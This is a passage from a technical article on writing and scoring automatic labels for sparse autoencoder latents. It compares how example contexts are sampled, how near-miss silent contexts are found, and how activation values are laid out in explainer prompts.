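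On the standard test of 100 activating and 100 silent contexts, that detection gap amounts to 38 more correct answers. A scorer should easily reject random text unrelated to buffers. If it rejected all 100 silent contexts under both labels, it recognised 48 activating contexts with the narrow label and 86 with the broad one. So the concept of a buffer probably accounts for only about half of the places where the latent fires. A short list of related words covers most of the rest, so they aren't noise. An early-layer latent like this may simply respond to the letters "buff".

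The layer 32 latent shows the opposite problem. From the top contexts, the explainer wrote a label about food and events with food, often leftovers, and the label scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. From a random sample, it wrote that the tokens "often precede or succeed prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity", which describes most English text. This second label scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, about the same as labels for a randomly initialised SAE.

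Food appears in this latent's contexts at nearly every level of activation, not only when it fires strongly, and the explainer failed to identify it. The 200 test contexts are 100 activating ones, drawn equally from all ten deciles, and 100 silent ones. A label that fitted only the top decile could therefore get at most 110 right, for a detection score of 0.55. The food label got about 178 right, so even if the scorer rejected every silent context, it must have correctly classified at least 78 of the activating ones.

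The vague label suggests that the explainer missed the theme of the examples. If the latent fires on ordinary words such as "of" and "some" in sentences about food, the marked tokens suggest a grammatical pattern, and the theme appears only in the surrounding text. Forty strongly activating examples about dinner make the theme easy to see, but in a random sample, food may be mentioned only in passing, and the explainer can describe the grammar instead.

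The two cases need opposite remedies, and there is no way to tell in advance which kind a latent is. An easy precaution is to write one label from each sample and keep the one that scores better on a shared set of contexts. The chosen label then needs a final score on fresh contexts, because picking the higher of two scores slightly overstates how good the label is.

### Which test contexts favour which labels

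The comparison favors quantile sampling. Paulo and colleagues test all labels on contexts with the same mix of deciles that quantile sampling shows to the explainer, so 90% of the activating contexts used to test labels from top contexts come from below the top decile. EleutherAI suggests this as an explanation for its own results, since scores should rise when the examples for explaining and testing come from the same distribution.

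The choice of activating test contexts can change which of two labels scores higher, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a narrow label lets the scorer reject 92% of non-activating contexts and recognise 52% of activating ones, including 95% of those in the top decile. With a broad label, the corresponding figures are 86%, 62% and 90%. On contexts from all deciles, the narrow label scores 0.72 and the broad one 0.74, matching the medians that Paulo and colleagues report. If all the activating test contexts came from the top decile, the narrow label would score about 0.94 and the broad one 0.88.

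Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that broad sampling would lose its advantage if explanations were tested only on the strongest activations. They see this as a reason to distrust such tests, which were standard in earlier work. Atkinson and Feucht describe the OpenAI team's scores as more encouraging on a mix of top-activating and random excerpts. That mix is an easy test for a label written from top excerpts, because the label only has to distinguish the strongest activations from text where the neuron is mostly inactive.

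So the results support only the claim that labels from a broad sample better predict where a latent fires at all. Whether labels should predict this depends on whether weak firings are part of a latent's meaning.

### The dispute over weak activations

One view is that a latent represents the concept visible in its strongest activations, and that its weak activations are mostly leakage. Bricken and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view, from a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of their training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. When the latent is barely active, only 25% of the tokens are in Arabic script, compared with 98% when its activation is above 5.

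This pattern could arise if an SAE learns a direction slightly off the one that the subject model uses for a concept. If the angle between the two directions is 20 degrees, an unrelated concept that lies in the direction of the error can activate the latent about a third as strongly as the real concept does ($\sin 20° / \cos 20° \approx 0.36$), ignoring the latent's threshold. Bricken and colleagues mention such a misalignment as a possible reason why low activations fit their interpretations less well.

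A second model, which differed only in its random starting point, had a closely matching Arabic latent in its own SAE. This latent's activations correlated at 0.91 with the original's, but it was more specific to Arabic at low activations. At least some of the original's weak firings therefore seem to be accidents of one training run, and a label shouldn't have to describe them.

Strong activations also have more effect on the subject model's output. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, a latent's effect on the output is nearly proportional to its activation. They argue, though not conclusively, that this should roughly hold in deeper models too. They therefore consider it most important to interpret the large activations correctly.

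*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an essay on Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, makes the opposing case. Its main example is the latent Anthropic named after the Golden Gate Bridge. The essay accepts the name for very high activations but argues that it misdescribes the latent as a whole. It estimates, by eye from Anthropic's graph, that very high activations are less than 10% of the latent's firings. In a median case, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, according to Anthropic's own automated ratings.

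The essay also objects to equal-width sampling, at least for display, because showing a few examples from each interval makes the intervals look equally common. In the invented distribution above, the top two intervals supply 40% of an equal-width sample but only 1.5% of the firings. The essay suggests printing each interval's share of activations beside its examples, which would take almost no extra work.

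A commenter agrees that people shouldn't interpret a latent by its maximum, but points out that removing small activations harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones. The commenter proposes weighting each firing by its activation. For the invented latent, if we assign each context the midpoint of its interval, contexts below 2 make up 80% of firings and 52% of total activation, while those above 6 make up 1.5% of firings and 7% of total activation. Weighting gives strong activations more influence, but not nearly enough to justify a label based on the top ten contexts alone.

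Weak firings can also look like noise because the proposed label is too strict. Bricken and colleagues tested a DNA latent against a simple rule for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. At low activations, the latent often fired on text that the rule didn't match. They examined a sample of these disagreements and found that nearly all were DNA in a format the rule missed, such as triplets separated by spaces. The buffer latent's firings outside the narrow label also had a recognisable pattern.

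The evidence suggests that weak activations are a mix of describable firings and noise, in proportions that vary from latent to latent. Even labels written from examples across the whole distribution fit the lowest deciles less well, as one would expect if some of those firings have no describable cause. EleutherAI found the same decline, with a steeper drop for smaller dictionaries. But much of the lower range is describable, and dismissing all of it as noise would hide real errors in a label. It seems safer to treat weak firings as noise only after a label has failed on them and a second label, written with those contexts in the prompt, has done no better.

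### How many contexts

Paulo and colleagues also varied the number of contexts in the prompt. The table again gives medians and interquartile ranges.

| Score | 10 contexts | 20 contexts | 40 contexts | 60 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 (0.62–0.85) | 0.74 (0.64–0.85) | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.75 (0.66–0.85) |
| Detection | 0.71 (0.58–0.82) | 0.72 (0.60–0.84) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.73 (0.62–0.84) |
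| Embedding | 0.64 (0.54–0.74) | 0.66 (0.54–0.76) | 0.68 (0.57–0.80) | 0.68 (0.57–0.79) |

Showing 40 contexts instead of 10 raises fuzzing and detection scores by 0.03, about as much as switching from top-only to quantile sampling. Most of the improvement is among the harder latents. The lower quartile rises by 0.05 on both scores, while the upper quartile rises by 0.01 on fuzzing and 0.03 on detection. Going from 40 to 60 contexts lowers scores by 0.01, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

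Sampling theory predicts some improvement with more examples. If 5% of a latent's firings have a distinct meaning, a random sample of 10 contexts misses that meaning 60% of the time, a sample of 40 misses it 13% of the time, and a sample of 60 only 5%. The larger prompt therefore contains more information, but the labels don't improve. At that point the limit is probably the explainer, which has to compress everything into one short description. Paulo and colleagues raise the same caveat, and a stronger explainer might benefit from a longer prompt.

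Forty excerpts is a reasonable default, and using 20 lowers the score by only about 0.02. The original OpenAI procedure used five, which is fewer than the smallest number Paulo and colleagues tested.

### Near-duplicate contexts

Showing forty contexts is useful only if they differ from one another. Top-*k* sampling is especially likely to select duplicates from web corpora, which contain many repeated passages. Copies of a passage produce nearly the same activations, so they rank next to one another. If a unit fires most strongly on a press release with 12 copies in the corpus, its top ten contexts may all be that press release. A random sample of 40 from 1,000 contexts that included all 12 copies would contain about 0.5 of them on average.

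Bricken and colleagues removed repeated examples from their prompts and excluded the small number of latents left with fewer than 20 examples. They also drew their examples from a 100-million-token collection that included only ten tokens from each text, which limited how often one text could appear.

Exact matching misses copies with small edits or a different starting point. A better filter goes down the list of candidates and skips any context that shares more than half of its five-token sequences with one already chosen. A 32-token context contains 28 such sequences. Changing one token in the middle leaves 23 of them intact, and shifting the window by eight tokens leaves 20, so the filter skips both kinds of copy. Allowing only one context per document keeps a long article from supplying many different examples of one narrow subject.

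A latent may fire only on one repeated text, such as a particular licence, in which case the filter will leave two or three contexts out of hundreds. The number of contexts removed is useful to the explainer, or to a person checking the label later.

### Units with several meanings

Top-*k* sampling can miss some of a unit's meanings even when there are no duplicates, because the meaning with the strongest activations can fill the list. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 10 on citations and 6 on Korean text. If at least ten citations activate it above 6, the top ten examples will contain no Korean text, however common it is in the rest of the record.

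Bricken and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to Arabic script. Only one of the 512 neurons in their layer had any Arabic among its top 20 examples, and those 20 comprised one example in Arabic, 18 in English and one in Cyrillic script. Yet the layer clearly represents Arabic, since the SAE found a latent for it as a combination of many neurons. The neuron whose activity most resembled that latent's responds to a mix of non-English languages, and Arabic makes up a small share of its activations. Anyone labelling these neurons from their top examples would conclude that none of them has much to do with Arabic.

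Newer methods for explaining neurons with several meanings still often start from the highest-activating examples. *NeuronScope* (2026) divides the work among several language-model agents, one of which writes broad initial explanations from high-activation examples. Initial explanations based on such examples can only cover meanings that strongly activate the neuron.

Sampling from the whole range brings the other meanings into the prompt, but the explainer still has to separate them and may instead write one vague sentence that covers everything, as with the food latent. Embedding each context as a vector, clustering the vectors, and drawing a few contexts from every cluster can help. A meaning that accounts for 5% of firings then gets several examples instead of the two that a random sample of 40 would contain on average. The prompt should include a note that the sample is balanced in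 this way, because otherwise the explainer may present a rare meaning as a main one.

### Choosing by purpose

The best scheme depends on the range of activations over which the label will be used. If a monitor raises an alarm whenever a latent is active, its label should be based on quantile or random samples, since weak activations will trigger most of the alarms. If the alarm sounds only above half the maximum activation, the examples should come from above that threshold, and the label should state that threshold. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* illustrates the trade-off with a "code error" latent: an alarm at any activation would often go off on correct code, while a higher threshold would miss some errors.

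Explanations used for steering should instead emphasize the top-activating contexts. To make Claude talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, Anthropic fixed the latent at ten times the maximum it reaches in ordinary text. Top contexts are the closest observable guide to what such an intervention will do, but the intervention still has to be tested.

A mixture is the sensible default for a public catalogue, since its uses are unknown. A recipe like Delisle and Tan's, extended to 40 contexts with a few from the middle of the activation range, shows the explainer both the clearest cases and the common ones. Sampling from equal-width activation bands is a good alternative for neurons, or for latents with a long tail of weak activations.

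Whatever the scheme, the test contexts should come from the range the label is meant to cover, and anyone publishing a score should report that range. Comparisons between dictionaries also need to use the same scheme for each. For rare latents, there may be little choice about which contexts to show, since the explainer may need every context that isn't kept for testing.

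## Adding contexts on which the unit stays silent

A prompt that contains only activating contexts doesn't show the explainer where a unit stays silent, so a label that is too broad can still fit every example. Forty sentences about dinner, for instance, fit "food", "household activities" and "English text", and the explainer has to guess how broad the label should be. Silent contexts, in which the unit has zero activation on every token, can show that a guess is too broad.

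### The "stop" latent

The latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't" shows what silent contexts can and can't do. The table applies three labels to four invented contexts: "the word stop", which is too broad; "stop after don't", which is too narrow; and a third that is slightly too broad.

| Context | Latent | "the word stop" | "stop after don't" | "stop after a negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
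| please don't stop now | fires | fires | fires | fires |
| the rain won't stop | fires | fires | silent (wrong) | fires |
| she waited at the bus stop | silent | fires (wrong) | silent | silent |
| we can't stop here | silent | fires (wrong) | silent | fires (wrong) |

The silent context about the bus stop rules out the label "the word stop", and "we can't stop here" also rules out "stop after a negative". No silent context can rule out "stop after don't", because the latent fires everywhere that label applies; ruling it out takes an activating context with "won't". Silent contexts can therefore only make a label narrower, and a prompt still needs varied activating contexts to keep the label broad enough.

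Activating contexts contain some indirect evidence about how broadly a latent fires. Suppose "stop" follows "don't" or "won't" in a fifth of its occurrences. If the latent fired on every "stop", the chance that ten random activating contexts all had one of those two words would be about one in ten million. An explainer that noticed this could reject the broad label without seeing a silent context. But the inference fails when most occurrences of the word meet the restriction anyway. If 95% of occurrences of a word are in lower case, forty random examples will all be in lower case 13% of the time, even for a latent that ignores case.

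Explainers also miss restrictions that are probably visible in their examples. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains an explainer using feedback from activations, gives two cases from Neuronpedia. In the first, the label was web development instructions, but texts written to fit it didn't activate the latent at all. The latent responds to code in Dart, a programming language, and texts written from a label that named Dart activated it strongly. In the second, the label was third-person singular verbs, but the latent fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. A JavaScript tutorial that didn't activate the first latent would have counted against its label, as would a sentence with "she hates" that didn't activate the second.

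Such labels may be common. EleutherAI had a language model write ten sentences from each of 300 labels for GPT-2 latents, aiming to activate the latent each label described. For a significant fraction of the labels, none of the ten sentences did. Some of those failures could be due to the model that wrote the sentences rather than the labels.

### Why random silent contexts seldom help

Random contexts are the easiest silent contexts to find, since a typical latent is silent almost everywhere. But a random context is evidence against a label only if the label applies to it. The label "the word stop" and the correct label both predict silence on a paragraph about tax law, so that paragraph can't help the explainer choose between them.

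If "stop" occurs once in 10,000 tokens, five random contexts of 32 tokens contain it with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{160} \approx 0.016$$

Five random contexts would fail to rule out the explanation "the word stop" more than 98% of the time. A 95% chance of including at least one "stop" would require about 30,000 tokens, or more than 900 contexts.

The same calculation applies to any label that is too broad. The table gives the probability that at least one random silent context contradicts the label.

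| Share of random contexts the label wrongly covers | 5 silent contexts | 40 silent contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 33% |
| 0.32% ("the word stop") | 1.6% | 12% |

Random contexts therefore help rule out extremely broad labels. The food latent's second label, about words near prepositions and articles, covers nearly all English text, so a handful of silent contexts would have contradicted it. But random contexts are almost no help in distinguishing a latent that fires on a word from one that fires on that word only in a particular setting. Paulo and colleagues point out the same limit for the random contexts used in scoring, and note that most latents are active in less than 0.1% of the corpus. As dictionaries grow and latents become more specific, random text will fail to rule out more of the plausible wrong labels.

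The alternative is to look for near-miss contexts, which resemble the activating ones but leave the unit silent. There are four main ways to find them.

### Contexts where a similar latent fires

Large dictionaries often have several specific latents where a smaller dictionary has one general latent, a pattern known as feature splitting. One latent might fire on "stop" after "don't" and another on "stop" in bus timetables. Such latents tend to have similar decoder directions, so the decoder can lead to near misses:

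1. Compute the cosine similarity between the target latent's decoder direction and every other one in the dictionary.
2. Take the few latents with the highest similarity.
3. Look up where they fire in the stored activation record.
4. Discard every context in which the target fires too, and sample from the rest.

The fourth step matters because similar latents often fire together. If the target is active in 80% of a neighbour's contexts and the program skips this step, eight out of ten "silent" examples in the prompt will actually activate the target. The right concept would then appear in both the activating and the "silent" examples, and the explainer might exclude it from the label. EleutherAI tried using neighbours as a source of counterexamples for scoring, but its method didn't fully account for latents firing together, so it put the results in an appendix.

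Checking the stored activations solves that problem but can leave few contexts to choose from. The method also depends on the dictionary having latents that capture the relevant distinction. If no latent responds to bus stops, the neighbours may all respond to text about refusing or continuing. Two latents with similar decoder directions can also fire on quite different texts, because a decoder direction describes what a latent adds to the layer's output.

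### Contexts that are close in an embedding space

An embedding model gives similar vectors to texts on similar subjects. To find near misses, the program embeds the corpus in short windows, finds those closest to the activating contexts, and drops any on which the latent fires. A corpus of 10 million tokens has about 312,500 windows of 32 tokens. They only need to be embedded once, because the same vectors can be used for every latent in every layer.

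Searching by embedding similarity works best for latents that respond to a subject. For a latent about leftovers, it should find passages about cooking that don't activate it, which would be evidence against the label "food". It works less well when the pattern depends on one word, because a single word may hardly affect the vector for a whole window. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that fires on words such as "plus". Its label scored 0.73 on simulation but only 0.43 on embedding similarity, which is below chance, because sentences with "plus" have little else in common. An embedding search for near misses to that latent would mostly return texts on the same subjects as the examples, with or without a "plus".

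The closest silent window may also come from a part of an activating document that lacks the trigger. Such a window can be a good contrast, but several from the same document could give the explainer information only about that document. The filters for duplicates and repeated documents should therefore apply to silent contexts too.

### Contexts with the top token but no activation

A more direct method finds the token on which the latent most often peaks, then searches the corpus for places where that token appears but the latent does not fire. In 10 million tokens, "stop" would appear about 1,000 times at the rate above. If the latent fires on 200 of these, the other 800 are near misses that contradict the explanation "the word stop". The search needs only the stored tokens and activations, so it takes almost no compute.

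Tokenizers usually have separate tokens for "stop", "Stop" and "stop" after a space, and the search should include all of them. Otherwise, if the silent examples are capitalised and the activating ones are lower-case, the explainer might wrongly attribute the difference in activation to case.

If the latent fires on every occurrence of the word, the search returns nothing, which suggests that the word alone is the right label. The method is weaker for latents whose peaks fall on many different tokens. For a latent that fires on "of" and "some" in sentences about food, silent contexts containing "of" differ little from random text. They would still contradict a label about prepositions, but they wouldn't help decide between "food" and "leftovers".

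### Edited activating contexts

The last method changes one part of an activating context and runs the result through the subject model and the SAE. For example, "please don't stop now" might be changed to "please do stop now" and "please don't start now". If the latent stops activating on both, its activation depends on both the negative and the verb. Edits that leave the latent active are also useful because they show which details the label can leave out.

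EleutherAI suggested two kinds of edit for scoring. One replaces the activating tokens with synonyms that don't activate the latent, and the other uses a masked language model, which fills in blanked-out words, to rewrite the surrounding text. EleutherAI also suggested asking a language model to write counterexamples from scratch, but warned that models are unreliable at writing text that almost contains a concept. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) use counterexamples produced with a language model's help to check whether latents that seem to represent reasoning really do. They also insert tokens into text to test whether the tokens alone activate the latent.

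An edited sentence can sound unnatural, and the latent may go silent for that reason rather than because the concept is gone. A language model that rewrites a sentence may also change several things at once, making it unclear which change silenced the latent. The method also takes the most compute of the four. Ten edits of 32 tokens for each of 131,000 latents add up to 42 million tokens, over four times the original corpus, and the subject model has to process them all.

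For a first attempt, the top-token search gives the best results for the effort when activations peak on a few tokens, and the embedding search is better when they don't. Neighbouring latents are a good addition in large dictionaries. Editing makes more sense for the few latents that someone plans to study closely.

### What near misses do to test scores

Near misses can go into the explainer's prompt to improve the label, or into the scorer's test to make it harder. Most published results are about the second use, and a lower score on a harder test doesn't show that adding the same contexts to the prompt would improve the label.

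Delisle and Tan give the most detailed figures. They gave their explainers only activating contexts, then tested whether scorers could distinguish activating contexts from silent ones. The silent contexts were either random or chosen because a latent with a similar decoder direction fired on them. The table gives mean scores for 100 random latents from each of eight standard SAEs. A score is the probability that the scorer rates an activating context above a silent one, so chance is 0.5.

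| Subject model | Qwen labels, random | Qwen labels, near-miss | Mistral labels, random | Mistral labels, near-miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
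| Gemma 2 2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |
| Average | 0.792 | 0.677 | 0.757 | 0.679 |

Every score is lower on near misses than on random contexts. On average, near misses remove about 40% of the margin above chance for Qwen's labels and 30% for Mistral's. Qwen's labels lead by 0.035 on random contexts, but that lead disappears on near misses. The scorer changes along with the explainer, so it's unclear which accounts for the lead, but a ranking based on random contexts may not hold on harder ones.

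Some of the fall must come from labels that are too broad. Some of it may be unavoidable, because two latents can divide a concept in a way that no short description captures. A near-miss test would then give a low score whatever examples the explainer was given. Paulo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which many labels couldn't distinguish between very similar latents, which could have the same two causes.

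The "stop" latent shows why the choice of test matters. Suppose that 60% of its firings follow "don't" and 40% follow "won't", and that the scorer applies every label perfectly. The table gives detection scores on 100 activating and 100 silent contexts.

| Label | Random silent contexts | Silent contexts containing "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| "stop after don't" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
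| "stop after don't or won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On random contexts, the broad label loses only 0.002, even though the latent doesn't activate on four out of five occurrences of "stop". The narrow label loses 0.20. The standard test therefore favours broad labels, and it would barely show the improvement if adding near misses to the prompt changed the label from "the word stop" to the exact one. An experiment on contrastive prompts (those that show the explainer both activating and non-activating contexts) also needs near misses in the test, and these should differ from the ones in the prompt.

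### Do they improve the labels?

The evidence on this question is much thinner. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue that automatic labels are too broad and take too little account of units with several meanings. They introduce a similarity-based way to find sentences that are close to the activating ones but leave the unit silent, a format that splits a label into components, and an explainer that refines its labels step by step in a tree. They report better explanations, but credit the format and the explainer. They use the silent sentences to falsify labels and expose biases in existing methods, so the improvement is not evidence that adding such sentences to an ordinary prompt helps.

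*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) puts two lists of texts in the explainer's prompt, one with the highest activations and one with zero activation. The explainer first writes down the topics that the activating texts share, giving more weight to those prominent in the strongest examples, and then rules out any that also appear in the zero-activation texts.

That rule is reasonable for random silent contexts, which seldom contain the right topic by chance, but it can fail badly with near misses. If the silent contexts include "She waited at the bus stop" and "Please don't start now", the explainer has to rule out both "stop" and "don't", which removes most of the correct label. For near misses, the prompt should instead have the explainer look for the combination of properties that appears in the activating contexts and is missing from the silent ones. A latent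 can also fail to fire on a text that clearly contains its concept, and under this rule one such text would be enough to eliminate the right answer.

Bricken and colleagues' recipe also includes 15 examples for contrast, but they scored the recipe as a whole, so their scores don't isolate what those examples contribute.

The comparisons published with delphi also leave open whether a contrastive prompt helps. EleutherAI and Paulo et al. varied the prompt's activating examples, activation values and use of step-by-step reasoning, among other things, but they gave the explainer only activating contexts in every comparison.

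HypotheSAEs, by Movva and colleagues (2025), has a different purpose. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, describes that purpose as finding natural-language concepts that predict a target variable. An overly broad label is a serious problem here because people will treat it as a hypothesis about new data. But prediction also depends on which latents the method selects, so accurate predictions wouldn't show that contrast had improved the wording.

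A simple, direct test would label the same 500 latents twice, once from 40 activating contexts and once from 30 activating contexts and 10 near misses. Testing both sets of labels on random and near-miss contexts would show whether precision improves and whether the labels become too narrow. They could become too narrow if an explainer that sees many silent examples adds unnecessary exceptions, such as "the word stop, except at bus stops".

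Until someone publishes such a test, the main argument for including near misses in the prompt is the reasoning behind the "stop" example. That argument is strong for latents that respond to a word only in a particular setting, but weak for those that respond to it everywhere.

### The cost in prompt length

Ten silent contexts of 32 tokens each add 320 tokens to a prompt. Paulo and colleagues' 40 activating contexts contain 1,280 tokens, so ten silent contexts would add 25% to that text and 40 would double it. The whole prompt would grow by a smaller percentage, because it also contains instructions, worked examples and lists of activation values, which follow each activating context but aren't needed for silent ones.

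EleutherAI measured an average explainer prompt at 963 tokens, of which 397 are the same for every latent and 566 are specific to one. Adding 320 tokens of near misses makes the prompt a third longer. Providers and local software can often process the shared part of a prompt once and cache it, but near misses differ for each latent, so they must be processed each time. The label stays at about 30 tokens.

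Replacing some activating contexts with silent ones keeps the prompt from getting longer. Halving the usual 40 activating contexts lowers the score by only about 0.02, so removing ten would probably lower it by about 0.01. If a rare latent has only a dozen activating contexts, the prompt already has room for near misses, and adding them doesn't use up examples that the test needs.

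## Writing tokens and activation values into the prompt

Each chosen context is stored as a row of tokens and a row of activations, which the labeller has to combine into one piece of text for the explainer. The longest layout for this text is nearly four times as long as the shortest. With a weak explainer, the layouts also produce labels of clearly different quality, but most of that difference disappears with a stronger one.

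### One context in several layouts

A hypothetical latent fires on idioms and has a maximum activation of 9.2 in the corpus. One of its contexts is "she was under the weather all week". In this example, each word is one token, and the activations are 4.1 on "under", 5.2 on "the", 8.3 on "weather", 0.4 on "all" and 0 on the rest.

Raw values like these take several tokens each, and their scale differs between units. Dividing by the unit's maximum, multiplying by ten and rounding down gives whole numbers from 0 to 10, in this case 4, 5, 9 and 0, so the firing on "all" is lost. A context that peaks below a tenth of the unit's maximum would show only zeros, and a sample from across the quantiles can contain many such contexts. Rounding up instead gives every positive activation a value of at least 1.

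Bills and colleagues put each token on its own line, followed by a tab and its value:

```
she	0
was	0
under	4
the	5
weather	9
all	0
week	0
```

Since most lines end in zero, a second list can repeat only the non-zero ones. The other layouts keep the sentence whole. They mark the active tokens with brackets, list them after the text, or do both, with or without values:

```
she was [under the weather] all week

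she was under the weather all week
under, the, weather

she was [under the weather] all week
under 4, the 5, weather 9

she was <<under the weather>> all week
Activations: ("under", 4), ("the", 5), ("weather", 9)
```

Paulo and colleagues use the last of these layouts. In the table, each word, number, punctuation mark, tab, line break and double bracket counts as one token, though real tokenizers merge some of the punctuation. The last column is for the same idiom in a 32-token context, which adds 25 silent tokens.

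| Layout | 7-token context | 32-token context |
|---|---|---|
| One token per line | 28 | 128 |
| One token per line, non-zero lines repeated | 40 | 140 |
| Brackets | 9 | 34 |
| Text and list | 13 | 38 |
| Brackets and list | 15 | 40 |
| Brackets and list with values | 18 | 43 |
| Double angle brackets, values after | 35 | 60 |

The one-per-line layout uses four tokens for every token of text, whether or not the unit fires on it. The double-angle layout uses about eight tokens for each active token and one for each inactive token, so it is longer on the short example, where nearly half the tokens are active, but less than half as long on the 32-token context. Forty contexts like the longer one take 5,120 tokens in the one-per-line layout and 2,400 in the double-angle layout.

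### The 2023 comparison

Lee and colleagues tested five of these layouts on neurons of GPT-2 XL: one token per line; text and list; brackets; brackets and list; and brackets and list with values. The new layouts marked or listed tokens at or above the 90th percentile of activation. All five used the same worked examples, rewritten to fit each layout.

They tried two explainers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For the simulation scores, they drew neurons equally from all 48 layers. They chose half of the sets at random and half from neurons whose OpenAI label had scored above 0.35. In a separate study, five of the authors rated labels from 1 to 5 without knowing which layout had produced them, giving 240 evaluations per explainer.

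| Layout | Prompt tokens | Simulation, GPT-3.5 | Simulation, GPT-4 | Rating, GPT-3.5 | Rating, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token per line | 2,338 | 0.172 | 0.175 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
| Text and list | 959 | 0.212 | 0.174 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Brackets | 886 | 0.189 | 0.174 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| Brackets and list | 1,032 | 0.207 | 0.168 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
| Brackets and list with values | 1,360 | 0.197 | 0.172 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

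With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, every new layout did significantly better than the original. The text-and-list layout did best, and raters chose its label as the best of the five 32.5% of the time, compared with 14% for the original. With GPT-4, neither the scores nor the ratings differed significantly.

Lee and colleagues consider the layout with brackets, a list and values to carry the same information as the original, but it scored 0.025 higher with GPT-3.5. The original probably scored lower because the numbers breaking up every sentence made it harder to read. Dropping the values raised the score by another 0.01, and dropping the brackets as well raised it slightly more. Lee and colleagues conclude that the explainers struggled with too much complexity.

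A further check compared GPT-3.5's labels for 3,880 neurons with OpenAI's published labels, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Similarity averaged 0.847 for the original layout and 0.880 for text and list. The original layout came last even though OpenAI had used it to write its labels, which should have favoured it. Another check used 19 "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns with a known answer. Text and list came closer to the answer than the original with both explainers, but with so few puzzles the difference was borderline significant.

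A better layout raised the human ratings about as much as a better explainer did. Switching GPT-3.5 from one token per line to the text-and-list layout raised its rating from 3.49 to 4.31, while GPT-4 with the original layout got 4.37. But many of the labels were hardly distinguishable. For one neuron, all five were about retail, and two were "words related to retail and stores" and "words and phrases related to retail and stores".

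The lack of a difference between layouts with GPT-4 rules out a large effect, but not a small one. The simulator was always GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, because OpenAI's API did not give token probabilities for GPT-4. This simulator may have made poor use of GPT-4's labels, and so could have missed differences between them. On the neurons with good OpenAI labels, GPT-3.5's labels scored 0.293 with their best layout and GPT-4's scored no more than 0.228 with any layout, whereas people rated GPT-4's labels higher. The human ratings averaged about 4.3 out of 5, which left little room for improvement.

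Both explainers are old, and a current frontier model should read any of these layouts without trouble, so length is a better reason to choose between them. GPT-3.5's results are more relevant to small local models, which people often use to label millions of latents. For these models, text with the active tokens marked or listed is safer.

The length of the original layout also limited what else the prompt could hold. Most of the models Lee and colleagues used accepted about 4,096 tokens, and the original prompt took up more than half of that with only five excerpts. The 40 contexts adopted in later work would not have fit.

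### What the values add

Paulo and colleagues labelled their test latents with and without activation values in the prompt to measure how much the values alone contribute. The table gives medians and interquartile ranges.

| Score | With values | Without values |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.75 (0.65–0.86) |
| Detection | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.73 (0.60–0.84) |
| Embedding | 0.68 (0.57–0.80) | 0.68 (0.58–0.79) |

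A change of 0.01 in the median is about the size of the noise. The lower quartile changes slightly more, by 0.02 on fuzzing and 0.03 on detection, so activation values may help with the harder latents. EleutherAI had earlier given its explainer various kinds of extra information, including values, for latents of GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B. Scores did not improve significantly, and the explainer tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels.

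The effect is small because an SAE latent is inactive on nearly every token, so most of the variation in its activation comes from whether it fires, which the marks already show. Paulo and colleagues make the same argument for treating a label as a yes-or-no classifier. The argument applies less well to neurons, which are active to some degree on a large share of tokens and vary mainly in how strongly they activate.

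The marks don't show which contexts have the strongest activations. In a sample from the whole activation range, a context that peaks at 9 and one that peaks at 1 look equally important. Adding one number per context would fix this, as would grouping the contexts by strength under headings. Bricken and colleagues did the latter when they gave their explainer the interval each example came from. By the counts above, the full value lists add 26 tokens per context, or 1,040 for 40 contexts, while a single number per context would add about 120 in total. Leaving out all the values loses only about 0.01, so using a single number is unlikely to lose more than that.

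### How much text to show

Paulo and colleagues also varied the length of the contexts in the prompt and concluded that it makes no significant difference. The median fuzzing score was 0.75 with 16 tokens, 0.76 with 32 and 0.74 with 64. The detection score was 0.74 with both 16 and 32. Embedding similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.67 to 0.65 as the contexts grew, but this score agrees poorly with human ratings.

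Short contexts therefore shorten the prompt, and the typical label is about as good. Forty contexts of 16 tokens contain 640 tokens of text, half as many as the default.

The latents that need long contexts are atypical, though. Suppose a latent fires when a text repeats a phrase from a hundred tokens earlier. A 32-token context shows only the second copy, so the explainer gets forty unrelated phrases. A handful of latents like this among 500 would barely change the median, even if a longer context turned all their labels from useless to accurate.

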